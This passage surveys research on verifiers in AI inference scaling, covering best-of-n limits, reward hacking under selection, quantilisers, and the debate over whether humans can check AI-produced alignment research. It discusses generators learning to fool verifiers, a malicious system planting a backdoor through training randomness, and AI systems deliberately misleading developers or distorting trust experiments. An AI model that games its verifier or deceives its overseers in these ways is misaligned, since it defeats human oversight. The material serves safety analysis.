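which is the generator's true success rate. The errors are predictable in bulk, but the scaffold has to act on a single accepted answer. Selection has also discarded most of the wrong answers that the verifier judged correctly, so the verifier's mistakes are a much larger share of what remains.

The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the verifier has to be. When only 1% of answers are correct (p = 0.01), the verifier can accept at most 0.9% of wrong answers if the ceiling is to reach 50%. Rejecting correct answers does much less damage. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting some correct ones only makes the search longer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) therefore separates proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs, from unit tests and model judges, which make both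 kinds of error.

They measured the ceiling on short programming tasks, using each benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check whether programs were actually correct. For several weaker models, the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap. They then weighed the benefit of returning correct programs against a penalty for returning wrong ones. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored the compute each attempt used, and it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one. These models are old, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any generator whose verifier accepts wrong answers.

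The formula also predicts that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong when it follows many failures, because the problem probably has a low p. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts re-examine accepted answers. The experts found that 28% were wrong after two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. A large language model that re-examined the answers in the last group flagged only 13% as wrong, so developers who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the ceiling.

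### Asking the verifier again

One remedy is to check each answer several times and accept it only if it passes most of the checks. If the errors were independent, only about 0.09% of wrong answers would pass a majority of nine checks, and the ceiling for p = 0.01 would rise from 8% to 92%.

Real judges share many of their errors. Iyengar compared a single call with a majority vote of nine calls, each sent to one of eight language-model judges at random. On 500 mathematics problems, using nine calls raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The share of problems on which the system returned a correct answer barely changed. A third of the wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote is more likely than a single call to accept such answers.

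On graduate-level science questions, the judges agreed less about wrong answers, and voting over nine calls added 4.8 percentage points at n = 64. In general, voting raises the ceiling only if it helps correct answers by a larger factor than wrong ones. It removes random errors but not a blind spot that all the judges share.

The false-positive rate also depends on the generator. Iyengar reports that an early benchmark's ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o could still have the higher ceiling, because it wrote far fewer wrong programs. A developer who measured the tests' false-positive rate on Vicuna-7B and then switched to GPT-4o would have greatly underestimated it.

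### When the highest score wins

Most learned verifiers return a score instead of a verdict. Iyengar proves that as the number of answers n grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all answers above some threshold. A verifier's accuracy on typical answers therefore matters less as n grows.

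Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this as a contest between two groups. Among n answers, about np are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong, and best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores is then roughly

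μ + σ√(2 ln n).

The mean counts once, while the standard deviation is multiplied by a number that keeps growing. Correct answers can therefore score higher on average and still lose at large n, if the scores of wrong answers vary more. For normal distributions with different means and different spreads, there are four phases:

| Scores of correct answers, compared with wrong ones | From one draw to two | As n grows without limit | Typical curve |
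|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, larger spread | Success rises | Approaches 100% | Improves throughout |
| Lower mean, larger spread | Success falls | Approaches 100% | Worsens, then recovers |
| Higher mean, smaller spread | Success rises | Approaches 0% | Improves, then worsens |
| Lower mean, smaller spread | Success falls | Approaches 0% | Worsens throughout |

For other distributions, whether accuracy rises or falls when going from one sample to two depends on whether a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. The limit as n grows depends on which group's scores have the heavier upper tail. Yano and colleagues call the third phase reward hacking, although the generator samples the same way at every n.

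In the third phase, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Take means of 1 and 0, and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, n* is e⁸, or about 2,980. If it is 1.5, n* is e², or about 7. A fairly small difference in spread decides whether a developer can safely draw thousands of answers or only a handful.

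This leading-order estimate ignores p and uses a rough approximation for the highest score, so n* is not exactly where success peaks. Suppose half of the generator's answers are correct. When the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, numerical integration puts the peak at about 65% near n = 5, which is close to the estimate. Success then falls to 46% at n = 100, worse than taking one answer at random, and to 21% at n = 1,000. When the standard deviation is 1.25, success peaks at about 74% near n = 30 and has fallen to 64% at the estimated n* of 2,980. A developer who relied on n* in this case would draw about 100 times too many answers, with a moderate loss in accuracy.

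*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (M and Karmakar, 2026) uses a simpler model, in which quality and score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The expected gain from best-of-n is then ρ times the gain with a perfect verifier, at every n. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 delivers half the gain, and drawing more answers never lowers the expected quality. The two models give different results because this one assumes that the verifier's errors are equally large for good and bad answers, which rules out a group of bad answers with unusually variable scores.

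The simple model also failed in tests in the paper that proposed it. On a program-writing task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the perfect verifier's result at n = 4,096. Real language-model judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 achieved 74% at n = 32, because they ranked the best answers well even though they ranked the rest poorly. A correlation measured on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how well selection will work, and it can mislead in either direction.

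### How the tail theory did on real scores

Yano and colleagues tested their theory with six reward models on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Counted problem by problem, 71% of cases met both conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall.

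Accuracy over all the problems nevertheless kept rising up to 8,192 draws with each of the four reward models that have full results. One likely reason is that the crossover often lies beyond 8,192 draws. Another is that real scores are often not normally distributed. For one reward model on one dataset, the scores of wrong answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for a normal distribution on only 9% of the problems. The score statistics therefore show that the conditions for an eventual decline are common, but they are much less informative about whether it will happen at a practical n. Where accuracy did decline, the drop was severe, from 16% at 32 draws to under 4% at 8,192 with the smallest of the four reward models.

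They also turned n* into a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 draws, a program fits two normal distributions to the scores so far and assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. It stops if the other distribution has the larger spread and the number of draws has passed the estimated n*. With a budget of 8,192 draws, this saved 21% to 32% of the compute and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. For the smallest reward model, the rule prevented only part of the loss on the declining problems, raising final accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%.

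The rule assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one, but wrong answers had the higher mean in 11% of cases. In most of those cases the rule never stops early. However, a verifier with a large blind spot would produce such cases, and the rule would not detect the problem.

### What the reward-hacking theorem proves

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for results that don't depend on normal distributions. Let r(u) be the average true quality of answers at score percentile u. The expected true quality of the answer that best-of-n returns is then

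∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The theorem covers any selection method with a single setting, such as n, under three conditions. First, raising the setting must shift probability steadily towards higher scores, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with u. Second, the derivative of the log-density with respect to the setting must also rise with u. Third, true quality must be bounded above and below. Best-of-n meets the first two conditions, and any rating on a fixed scale meets the third. Under these conditions, as the setting increases, expected true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

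This leaves four possible curves, which match the four phases in the table. As n grows, quality can improve throughout, improve and then decline (reward hacking), decline and then improve (called "reward grokking"), or decline throughout. If r is smooth, its slope at the two ends determines which curve applies. Quality declines at large n only if true quality falls as the score rises at the very top of the range.

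The theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", states that the curve inevitably has a simple shape. Despite the title, it doesn't imply that selection always does harm in the end. Two of the four curves end in improvement, and a verifier that still ranks its highest-scoring answers correctly needn't cause any decline.

Even the claim about shape is too broad. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 80th score percentiles and above the 99th have a true quality of 1, and all others 0. The expected quality of best-of-n is then 0.31 at n = 1, 0.42 at n = 3, 0.18 at n = 15 and 0.63 at n = 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds if r(u) changes direction at most once. Without that condition, a developer who sees quality fall after a peak can't assume that it will keep falling, or that a curve which has only risen so far will turn at most once. The test at the low end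 applies to values of n close to zero, and the peak may lie below n = 1. In that case, selection lowers quality from the first extra draw.

When there is a single peak, a developer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called HedgeTune, which takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and measurements of true quality, converts the scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which

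∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Suppose a verifier ranks answers perfectly except at the top. An answer's true quality equals its score percentile up to 0.95 and is zero for the top 5%. The expected quality of the best-scored of n answers is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. It rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.62 at n = 4, then falls to 0.32 at n = 20 and below 0.01 at n = 100. This verifier would do well on most accuracy tests because it orders 95% of answers correctly.

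Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 60,000 model-written responses, deliberately making the proxy wrong about the highest-scoring ones. They used a softer rule that picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. This rule uses sampling to approximate the score-tilted distribution used in training. With errors in the top 5%, it improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50.

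The main drawback of the method is that someone has to measure true quality, which the verifier was often meant to make unnecessary. Those measurements also need to cover the highest-scored answers. Best-of-1,000 returns an answer above the 99.9th percentile of verifier scores 63% of the time, but a random calibration sample of 1,000 answers will contain only about one that high. The method works well for small n and for verifier errors that affect a sizeable share of answers, but it could easily miss rare ones.

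### Quantilisers

All of these methods need some knowledge of the verifier's errors. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative that needs none. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a human would take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, a scaffold could approximate this by drawing 1,000 plans from the base distribution and choosing at random among the 100 with the highest scores.

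The guarantee follows in one step. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm that is never negative, therefore,

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

If one base action in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 takes a disastrous action at most once in 1,000 decisions. This holds even if the verifier gives every disastrous action a top score and the designers don't know what the disasters look like. Best-of-10,000 with the same verifier would pick a disastrous action more often than not.

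Best-of-n with a small n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no action more than n times as likely as it was before selection. At n = 10, the limit is the same as for a quantiliser with q = 0.1. Among rules that respect this limit, the quantiliser achieves the highest expected percentile, since it puts as much probability as allowed on the top-scoring actions. Its choice averages the 95th percentile, against the 91st for best-of-10. More practically, extra computing power doesn't weaken the quantiliser's guarantee. Drawing a million plans and choosing at random among the top 100,000 locates the top tenth more precisely, whereas taking the best of a million raises the limit to a factor of a million, which is too loose to be useful.

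A quantiliser can still favour bad answers. With the verifier whose top 5% of answers are worthless, choosing at random from the top 30% gives an expected quality of 0.69, which is better than best-of-n achieves at any n, but choosing from the top 10% gives 0.46 and from the top 5% gives 0. The bound limits how much worse the results can be than the base distribution, but designers still have to pick q without knowing where the verifier's errors begin.

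Quantilisers also give up the rare, excellent answers that make large searches attractive. If one plan in a million is a breakthrough, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will find it at most once in 100,000 tries, even if the verifier ranks it first. Lowering q to one in a million would find it reliably but also allow a millionfold increase in harm. The method therefore suits tasks where a good ordinary answer is enough.

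The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If developers have already trained the generator against the same verifier, and one in five of its plans fools that verifier, a tenfold limit on the increase doesn't rule out failure every time. The limit also applies to a whole plan only if the system scores and chooses among whole plans. A system that quantilises each of ten successive steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so a harmful sequence that the base distribution would almost never produce could become common.

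## Whether checking is easier than producing

Selection, steering and revision all rely on a verifier to recognise good answers that the generator produces only some of the time. If the verifier did no better than chance, generating more answers would not help. People usually expect it to do much better, because checking work seems easier than doing it. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this expectation precise for one large class of problems. The evidence is much less clear for the open-ended tasks that people would most like to delegate, and it mixes argument with measurement.

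### The formal case

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not a or not c) and (not b or not c).

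If someone proposes that a is false, b is true and c is false, a checker only has to confirm that each of the four brackets contains at least one true term. Each does, so the formula is satisfiable.

Brute force turns any such checker into a generator. A scaffold lists the possible assignments, runs the checker on each and returns the first that passes. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that for some problems in NP, no method finds solutions quickly in every case. The conjecture concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't settle how hard any particular task is.

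A stronger kind of judge makes the search short. Suppose it can tell whether a formula has any solution at all, even after someone has fixed some of the variables. A scaffold can then build a solution one variable at a time:

1. Does the formula have a solution? Yes.
2. Does it have one with a true? No, because c would have to be both true and false. So a is false.
3. With a false, does it have one with b true? Yes. So b is true.
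4. With those two fixed, does it have one with c true? No. So c is false.

Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction. For 100 variables, it takes 101 questions instead of up to 10³⁰ trials. It is also the purest form of steering, since the scaffold extends a partial answer wherever the judge approves. A verifier that could reliably tell whether a partial plan can still succeed would therefore be very close to a planner, even if it only output yes or no. Real verifiers make mistakes, which add up over many steps. A judge with an independent 1% chance of error on each question would get all 101 right only 36% of the time, although the simple checker would still catch a wrong final assignment.

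An appendix to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same intuition to language models. To solve a reasoning problem, a model has to find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, but to check a solution, it only has to inspect the steps it is given. This is a reason to expect checking to be easier on such problems, but it assumes the model inspects each step competently.

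In the formal case, it can also be easier to prove that something exists than to prove that it doesn't. One satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a way to give a similarly short proof for every unsatisfiable formula. Likewise, one successful attack proves that a program has a security hole, but proving that it has none means ruling out every possible attack. Most safety claims are like the claim that a program has no security hole.

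### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people rely too much on P and NP when they argue that checking is easier than producing. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier in general. As a counterexample from outside NP, he points out that writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

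The obvious reply is that, rather than every possible program, overseers only have to judge the particular program or plan in front of them, and they can refuse it if they aren't sure. Christiano says that if he asked for a program that halts and got one whose behaviour he couldn't determine, he would send it back and ask for another. This fits how errors affect a search, since rejecting good answers only makes it longer, while accepting bad ones (false positives) limits how good the result can be.

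Wentworth answers that an adversary would look for programs that seem certain to halt but don't. A checker could prevent this by accepting only programs without recursion whose loops all repeat a fixed number of times. Such programs always halt, and people can still write a great deal of useful software within this rule. The counterexample therefore matters little where such a rule exists, but nobody has found one for properties such as honesty, so Wentworth's point about adversaries still applies there.

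### The case for delegating alignment research

The dispute matters in practice because several researchers hope AI systems will do much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, while people mainly check it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the case for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build.

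His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By his estimate, a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Both committees may also fall for the same fashionable mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Still, the reviews clearly provide information, and they take about a hundredth as long as writing the paper.

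Leike expects people to need help with checking. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he described a hierarchy in which one model writes a codebase too large for a person to review and another points out possible bugs. The person only has to confirm each reported bug, which is much easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which Leike co-authored, gives some support for this. In one experiment, people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques written by a model. The critiques helped substantially, but people using them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

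He also argues that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than producing it, a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again.

Christiano takes a similar view but pays more attention to how much easier checking is. He places alignment research somewhere between mathematics, where recognising a good idea is far easier than having it, and subjects that rest on complicated judgments. He thinks fooling a reviewer is clearly easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he expects good work to become easier fairly soon as reviews get longer and informed critics join in. He points to a competition in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. Even laypeople, he says, can recognise the trick without much trouble once someone points it out.

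### The case against

Wentworth's main objection, made in a discussion of Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, is that choosing the research that looks most promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. He adds that proposals that both look good and are good should be far rarer than proposals that merely look good, because they must satisfy an additional, complicated condition. Christiano objects that this counting argument would also rule out proposals written by people, and that it gives the same result however skilled the reviewer is. Wentworth replies that human authors can inspect their own thinking and trust the process behind a proposal, as well as the text. This reply also weakens Leike's argument about human researchers, because colleagues who accept a person's proposal rely partly on that person not having searched for something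 that merely looks convincing.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that people often miss faults in the things they buy. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or chair, he would usually find a fault that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. A badly placed screen makes his neck sore hours later, and he doesn't connect the two. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice, and he expects delegated alignment research to have the same kind of faults.

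Shah replied that this answers a different claim, since checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. Hidden faults in a refrigerator are a reason to build one's own only if building a better one would take less effort than finding the faults. This reply seems right for shopping, but Wentworth's argument about AI needs only one property that people must get right to survive and can't check, such as whether a system is strategically deceiving them. Delegation is efficient if checking is easier than producing, but that doesn't make it safe when a single missed flaw could be fatal.

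The two also disagree about what the lack of clear counterexamples shows. Wentworth thinks people would mostly fail to notice flaws too subtle for them to verify, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. Christiano suggests looking at cases where the outcome eventually shows who was right. For example, a sceptic may not follow an argument that some software is vulnerable, but the person making the argument can demonstrate it by carrying out the attack.

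Leike concedes part of Wentworth's case. He thinks people probably can't reject every bad proposal without help, and he warns that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He adds that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

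### Research that can be tested

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith divides the research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a metric, such as how often a model cheats on tests. Other research resembles ordinary science, in which people interpret experiments and test their interpretations with further experiments. He is fairly optimistic about both, because people have a good record of evaluating work backed by experimental feedback or formal methods.

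He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which includes identifying new threats, clarifying what agency is and planning overall strategy. People evaluate this work mainly by thinking and arguing, without ever seeing the answer. Philosophy and political debate work the same way, and experts in them disagree persistently. Research is conceptual if no test is available before people need to rely on the result, so a theory of how AI systems might deceive their developers can start out as conceptual and become testable as models improve.

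Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the evaluation of the rest, for example by running many experiments on how well AI assistance helps human judges. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. One weakness, which he discusses at length, is that a system deliberately misleading its developers could also distort the experiments meant to show whether it can be trusted.

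His division explains much of the disagreement. Leike and Christiano's best examples, such as bugs and attacks, have a test at the end, while Wentworth's worst cases have no test or one that comes too late. The division doesn't settle how much of the necessary research falls on each side, which is probably the more important question.

### What models detect and what they explain

The first measurements on language models used much simpler tasks. Saunders and colleagues trained each of five models to answer questions, judge whether answers contained flaws, and write critiques of them. Each model learned all three jobs at once, so differences between the jobs couldn't come from training separate models. To compare these abilities on one scale, they used each one to choose the better of two answers. For judging, the choice was based on the model's own estimate of whether an answer was flawed.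 For critiquing, people read the model's critiques, and the answer with the more severe genuine flaw was rejected. On artificial tasks, a program replaced the people.

All the effects were small, because even a perfect judge could gain little from choosing between only two answers. Choosing by judgment or by critique still beat taking a single answer, except when a model couldn't do the task at all.

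Whether judging or critiquing worked better depended on the task. Judging worked better on summaries and satisfiability problems, which suggests that the models detected flaws they didn't put into words. For summaries, this difference stayed about the same as models grew. Critiquing worked better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

A result in either direction is hard to interpret. A model may judge a summary poor because its style resembles a careless writer's, without knowing of any particular flaw. In the other direction, the critic has an unfair advantage because it can suggest a flaw it isn't sure of and leave a person or program to check. Leike called the shortfall in explanation surprisingly small and said it had been hard to produce a clear case of it in later attempts, including one on code. He worried that it didn't shrink in larger models. These models are long obsolete,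 but the experiment is still valuable because it separates knowing that something is wrong from being able to say what is wrong.

### How the gap grows, and where it vanishes

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the generation-verification gap across several families of open models. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model grade each answer once, and kept those with good grades. The gap is the resulting rise in average quality. They also computed a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 98% to 99%, the gap is one percentage point but the relative gap is 50%.

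On school math problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. In larger models, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute when the grading method asked for written reasoning and a score. The absolute gap did not, partly because better models make fewer errors that grading could remove. When one model graded another's answers, the gap grew with the grader's ability and shrank with the generator's, because stronger generators make errors that are harder to spot.

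Song and colleagues then tested the theory on two tasks, starting with 4-by-4 sudoku. Of the models tested, only the largest showed a gap between checking and solving, even though general sudoku is a textbook case of a puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own grades raised this by 17 percentage points, roughly tripling its accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. A model may be unable to check a problem that is easy to check in theory, perhaps because its training data included many checked sums and few checked sudokus.

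The second was trivia, tested on 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, but grading improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model either knows a fact or doesn't.

The gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them can shrink with training. In experiments that repeatedly trained models on answers they had approved themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. Because training changes both the generator and the grader, a measured gap describes that pair only at the time of measurement.

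### Facts that models recognise but cannot recall

Recent evidence shows that a gap between checking and producing can exist even for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. At every stage, they asked a model to produce the answer, accept the correct one and reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

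All eight models learned to verify facts before they learned to produce them. With too little exposure to a fact, a model could do neither. With more, it could recognise the answer but not recall it, and with enough it could usually do both, although one of the smallest models never closed the gap between recognising and recalling. The training loss, which developers normally watch, fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

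Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. When a fact was replaced with an updated version, the models switched to producing the new answer, but as verifiers they accepted both the new answer and the outdated one.

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models were trained on, so they used real facts that the web covers to different degrees. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same three ranges, in the same order, across stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning didn't close the gap. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because the topics differ in more than coverage.

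### Models that produce what they cannot judge

An influential earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), seems to suggest the opposite. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing answers and at choosing the right answer from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then said, when asked about the story, that they had sketched only one design.

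The study compares models with people, so it doesn't show that the models judged worse than they wrote. Suppose people score 90% at writing and 95% at judging. A model that scores 95% at writing and 90% at judging would fit the pattern, but so would one that scores 92% at writing and 94% at judging. The study does show that we can't reliably infer how well a model judges from how well a person with the same writing skill judges. Writing like an expert is therefore weaker evidence of reviewing skill in a model than in a person.

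Agents showed a similar weakness in later tests. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded from 32 attempts at a command-line task. It scored each model on a scale from random choice (0%) to perfect choice (100%). On attempts by Tmax-9B and by a larger model, GLM-5.2, small models scored 22% to 47%, while GLM-5.2 itself scored 52% to 74%. Small models can produce successful attempts if they try often enough, but they often fail to recognize them. Their choices were still better than chance, so they were worth using.

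Writing a verifier can be harder than producing a solution or checking one. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests 19 models on writing programs that check whether an agent has done its task. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62 on a scale where 100 appears to mean perfect agreement with the correct verdicts. Every model's programs rejected valid solutions more often than they accepted invalid ones, and they accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) suggests a reason. Judging an existing solution requires recognition, but writing down in advance everything that should count as acceptable requires production, and models leave things out. The theory of NP assumes that a checker already exists, so it leaves out the work of writing one.

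### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for different kinds of gap between checking and producing. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps, which depend on recall, from computational gaps, which depend on search, and aesthetic gaps, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it. A result on sudoku is weak evidence about trivia, and results on either are weak evidence about judging a research proposal.

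A higher score for checking than for solving doesn't by itself show that a model can check. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and their verdicts were right more often than their steps were. But a model that called every step correct would be right exactly as often as its steps were, and if only 30% of the steps were correct, a model that called every step wrong would score 70%. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of whichever constant answer does better. The same problem affects safety tests. On one group of tasks in *VerifierBench*, the checkers written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attempts to cheat, but they also accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

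A third difference is whose answers the model judges. Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers to trivia questions, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves. A model should have more trouble rejecting its own wrong answers, because it already found them plausible. This could explain much of the conflict between the findings on facts. Trivia datasets also mix facts from all three ranges of exposure, and the gap exists in only one of those ranges.

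Finally, a model that can reason before its verdict may simply solve the problem again and compare. Suppose a model answers the question about Tim's cable bill with 34 (correct) 60% of the time, with 42 another 30%, and otherwise with errors that never repeat. As a verifier, it solves the problem afresh and accepts an answer only if the two match. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

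0.6² / (0.6² + 0.3²) = 80%,

a gap of 20 points. If the model instead answers 42 with probability 0.6 and 34 with probability 0.3, the same procedure gives 20%, which is 10 points below a single attempt. The model has no special skill at checking in either case. The gap measures only whether its most common answer is right, and the verifier shares every systematic error of the generator. To find out whether a model can really check, an experiment needs problems that the model can't solve, or a verdict given without room to solve them.

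### Ordinary answers and selected answers

Even a well-measured gap is only an average over the answers used in the test. M and Karmakar separate two properties that such tests don't distinguish. A verifier is sound if its acceptance of an answer is a reliable sign that the answer is true. It is robust under optimisation if a generator trained to win its approval can't reliably get false answers accepted. They think verifiers with both properties exist today only where checking has a formal basis, such as a proof checker, program execution or the rules of a game.

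Experiments suggest that how well a model checks answers depends on which wrong answers it sees. Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which a model repeatedly chose the better of two answers. Each further round generally helped less, which they attribute to the surviving answers being more likely to exploit the judge's errors. West and colleagues varied only the wrong options in a summarisation task. GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Davidson and colleagues asked models about the weekly music charts and found them much better at rejecting a random top-ten song than one that had held the position in question a week earlier or later.

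In the basketball test, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of wrong ones, so with half of the proposed scores correct, 87% of the accepted scores would be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten wrong scores is a near miss that the model always accepts, and that it accepts only about 2% of the others. A generator trained to get its scores accepted would learn to produce near misses. If all its wrong scores became near misses while half of its scores stayed correct, only 44% of the accepted scores would be correct, which is worse than using no verifier. A repeat of the original test would still show a large gap, because the verifier would not have changed.

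## Experiments on best-of-n selection

The effect of selection can be calculated for a given pattern of verifier errors, but only experiments can show which patterns real verifiers have. These experiments need a measure of true quality for a very large number of answers, including the few that the verifier ranks highest. Paying people to judge them all would cost too much, so experimenters use a stand-in, such as a larger reward model, an answer key or an accurate simulator.

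### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human comparisons, as true quality. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Each proxy then selected the answer it scored highest among n answers from a separate generator, and the gold model scored that answer.

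They shifted the scores so that a single answer averages zero, and found that the results for best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

where R is the average gold score of the selected answer. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises under light selection, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at 4 nats, or roughly the best of 150 answers, with a gain of 1. The gain is still 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000, so a developer who picks too large an n loses fairly little. Picking too large an n does more harm with a worse proxy. If β is 0.5, quality peaks at about six answers, and the gain is gone by about 150.

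Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. That prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit alone, because many formulas with two free coefficients can fit a curve that rises and then falls.

Random errors in the proxy explain why quality improves less than the proxy's scores do, but under simple assumptions they can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to give longer answers higher scores may keep doing so after the extra length has stopped helping.

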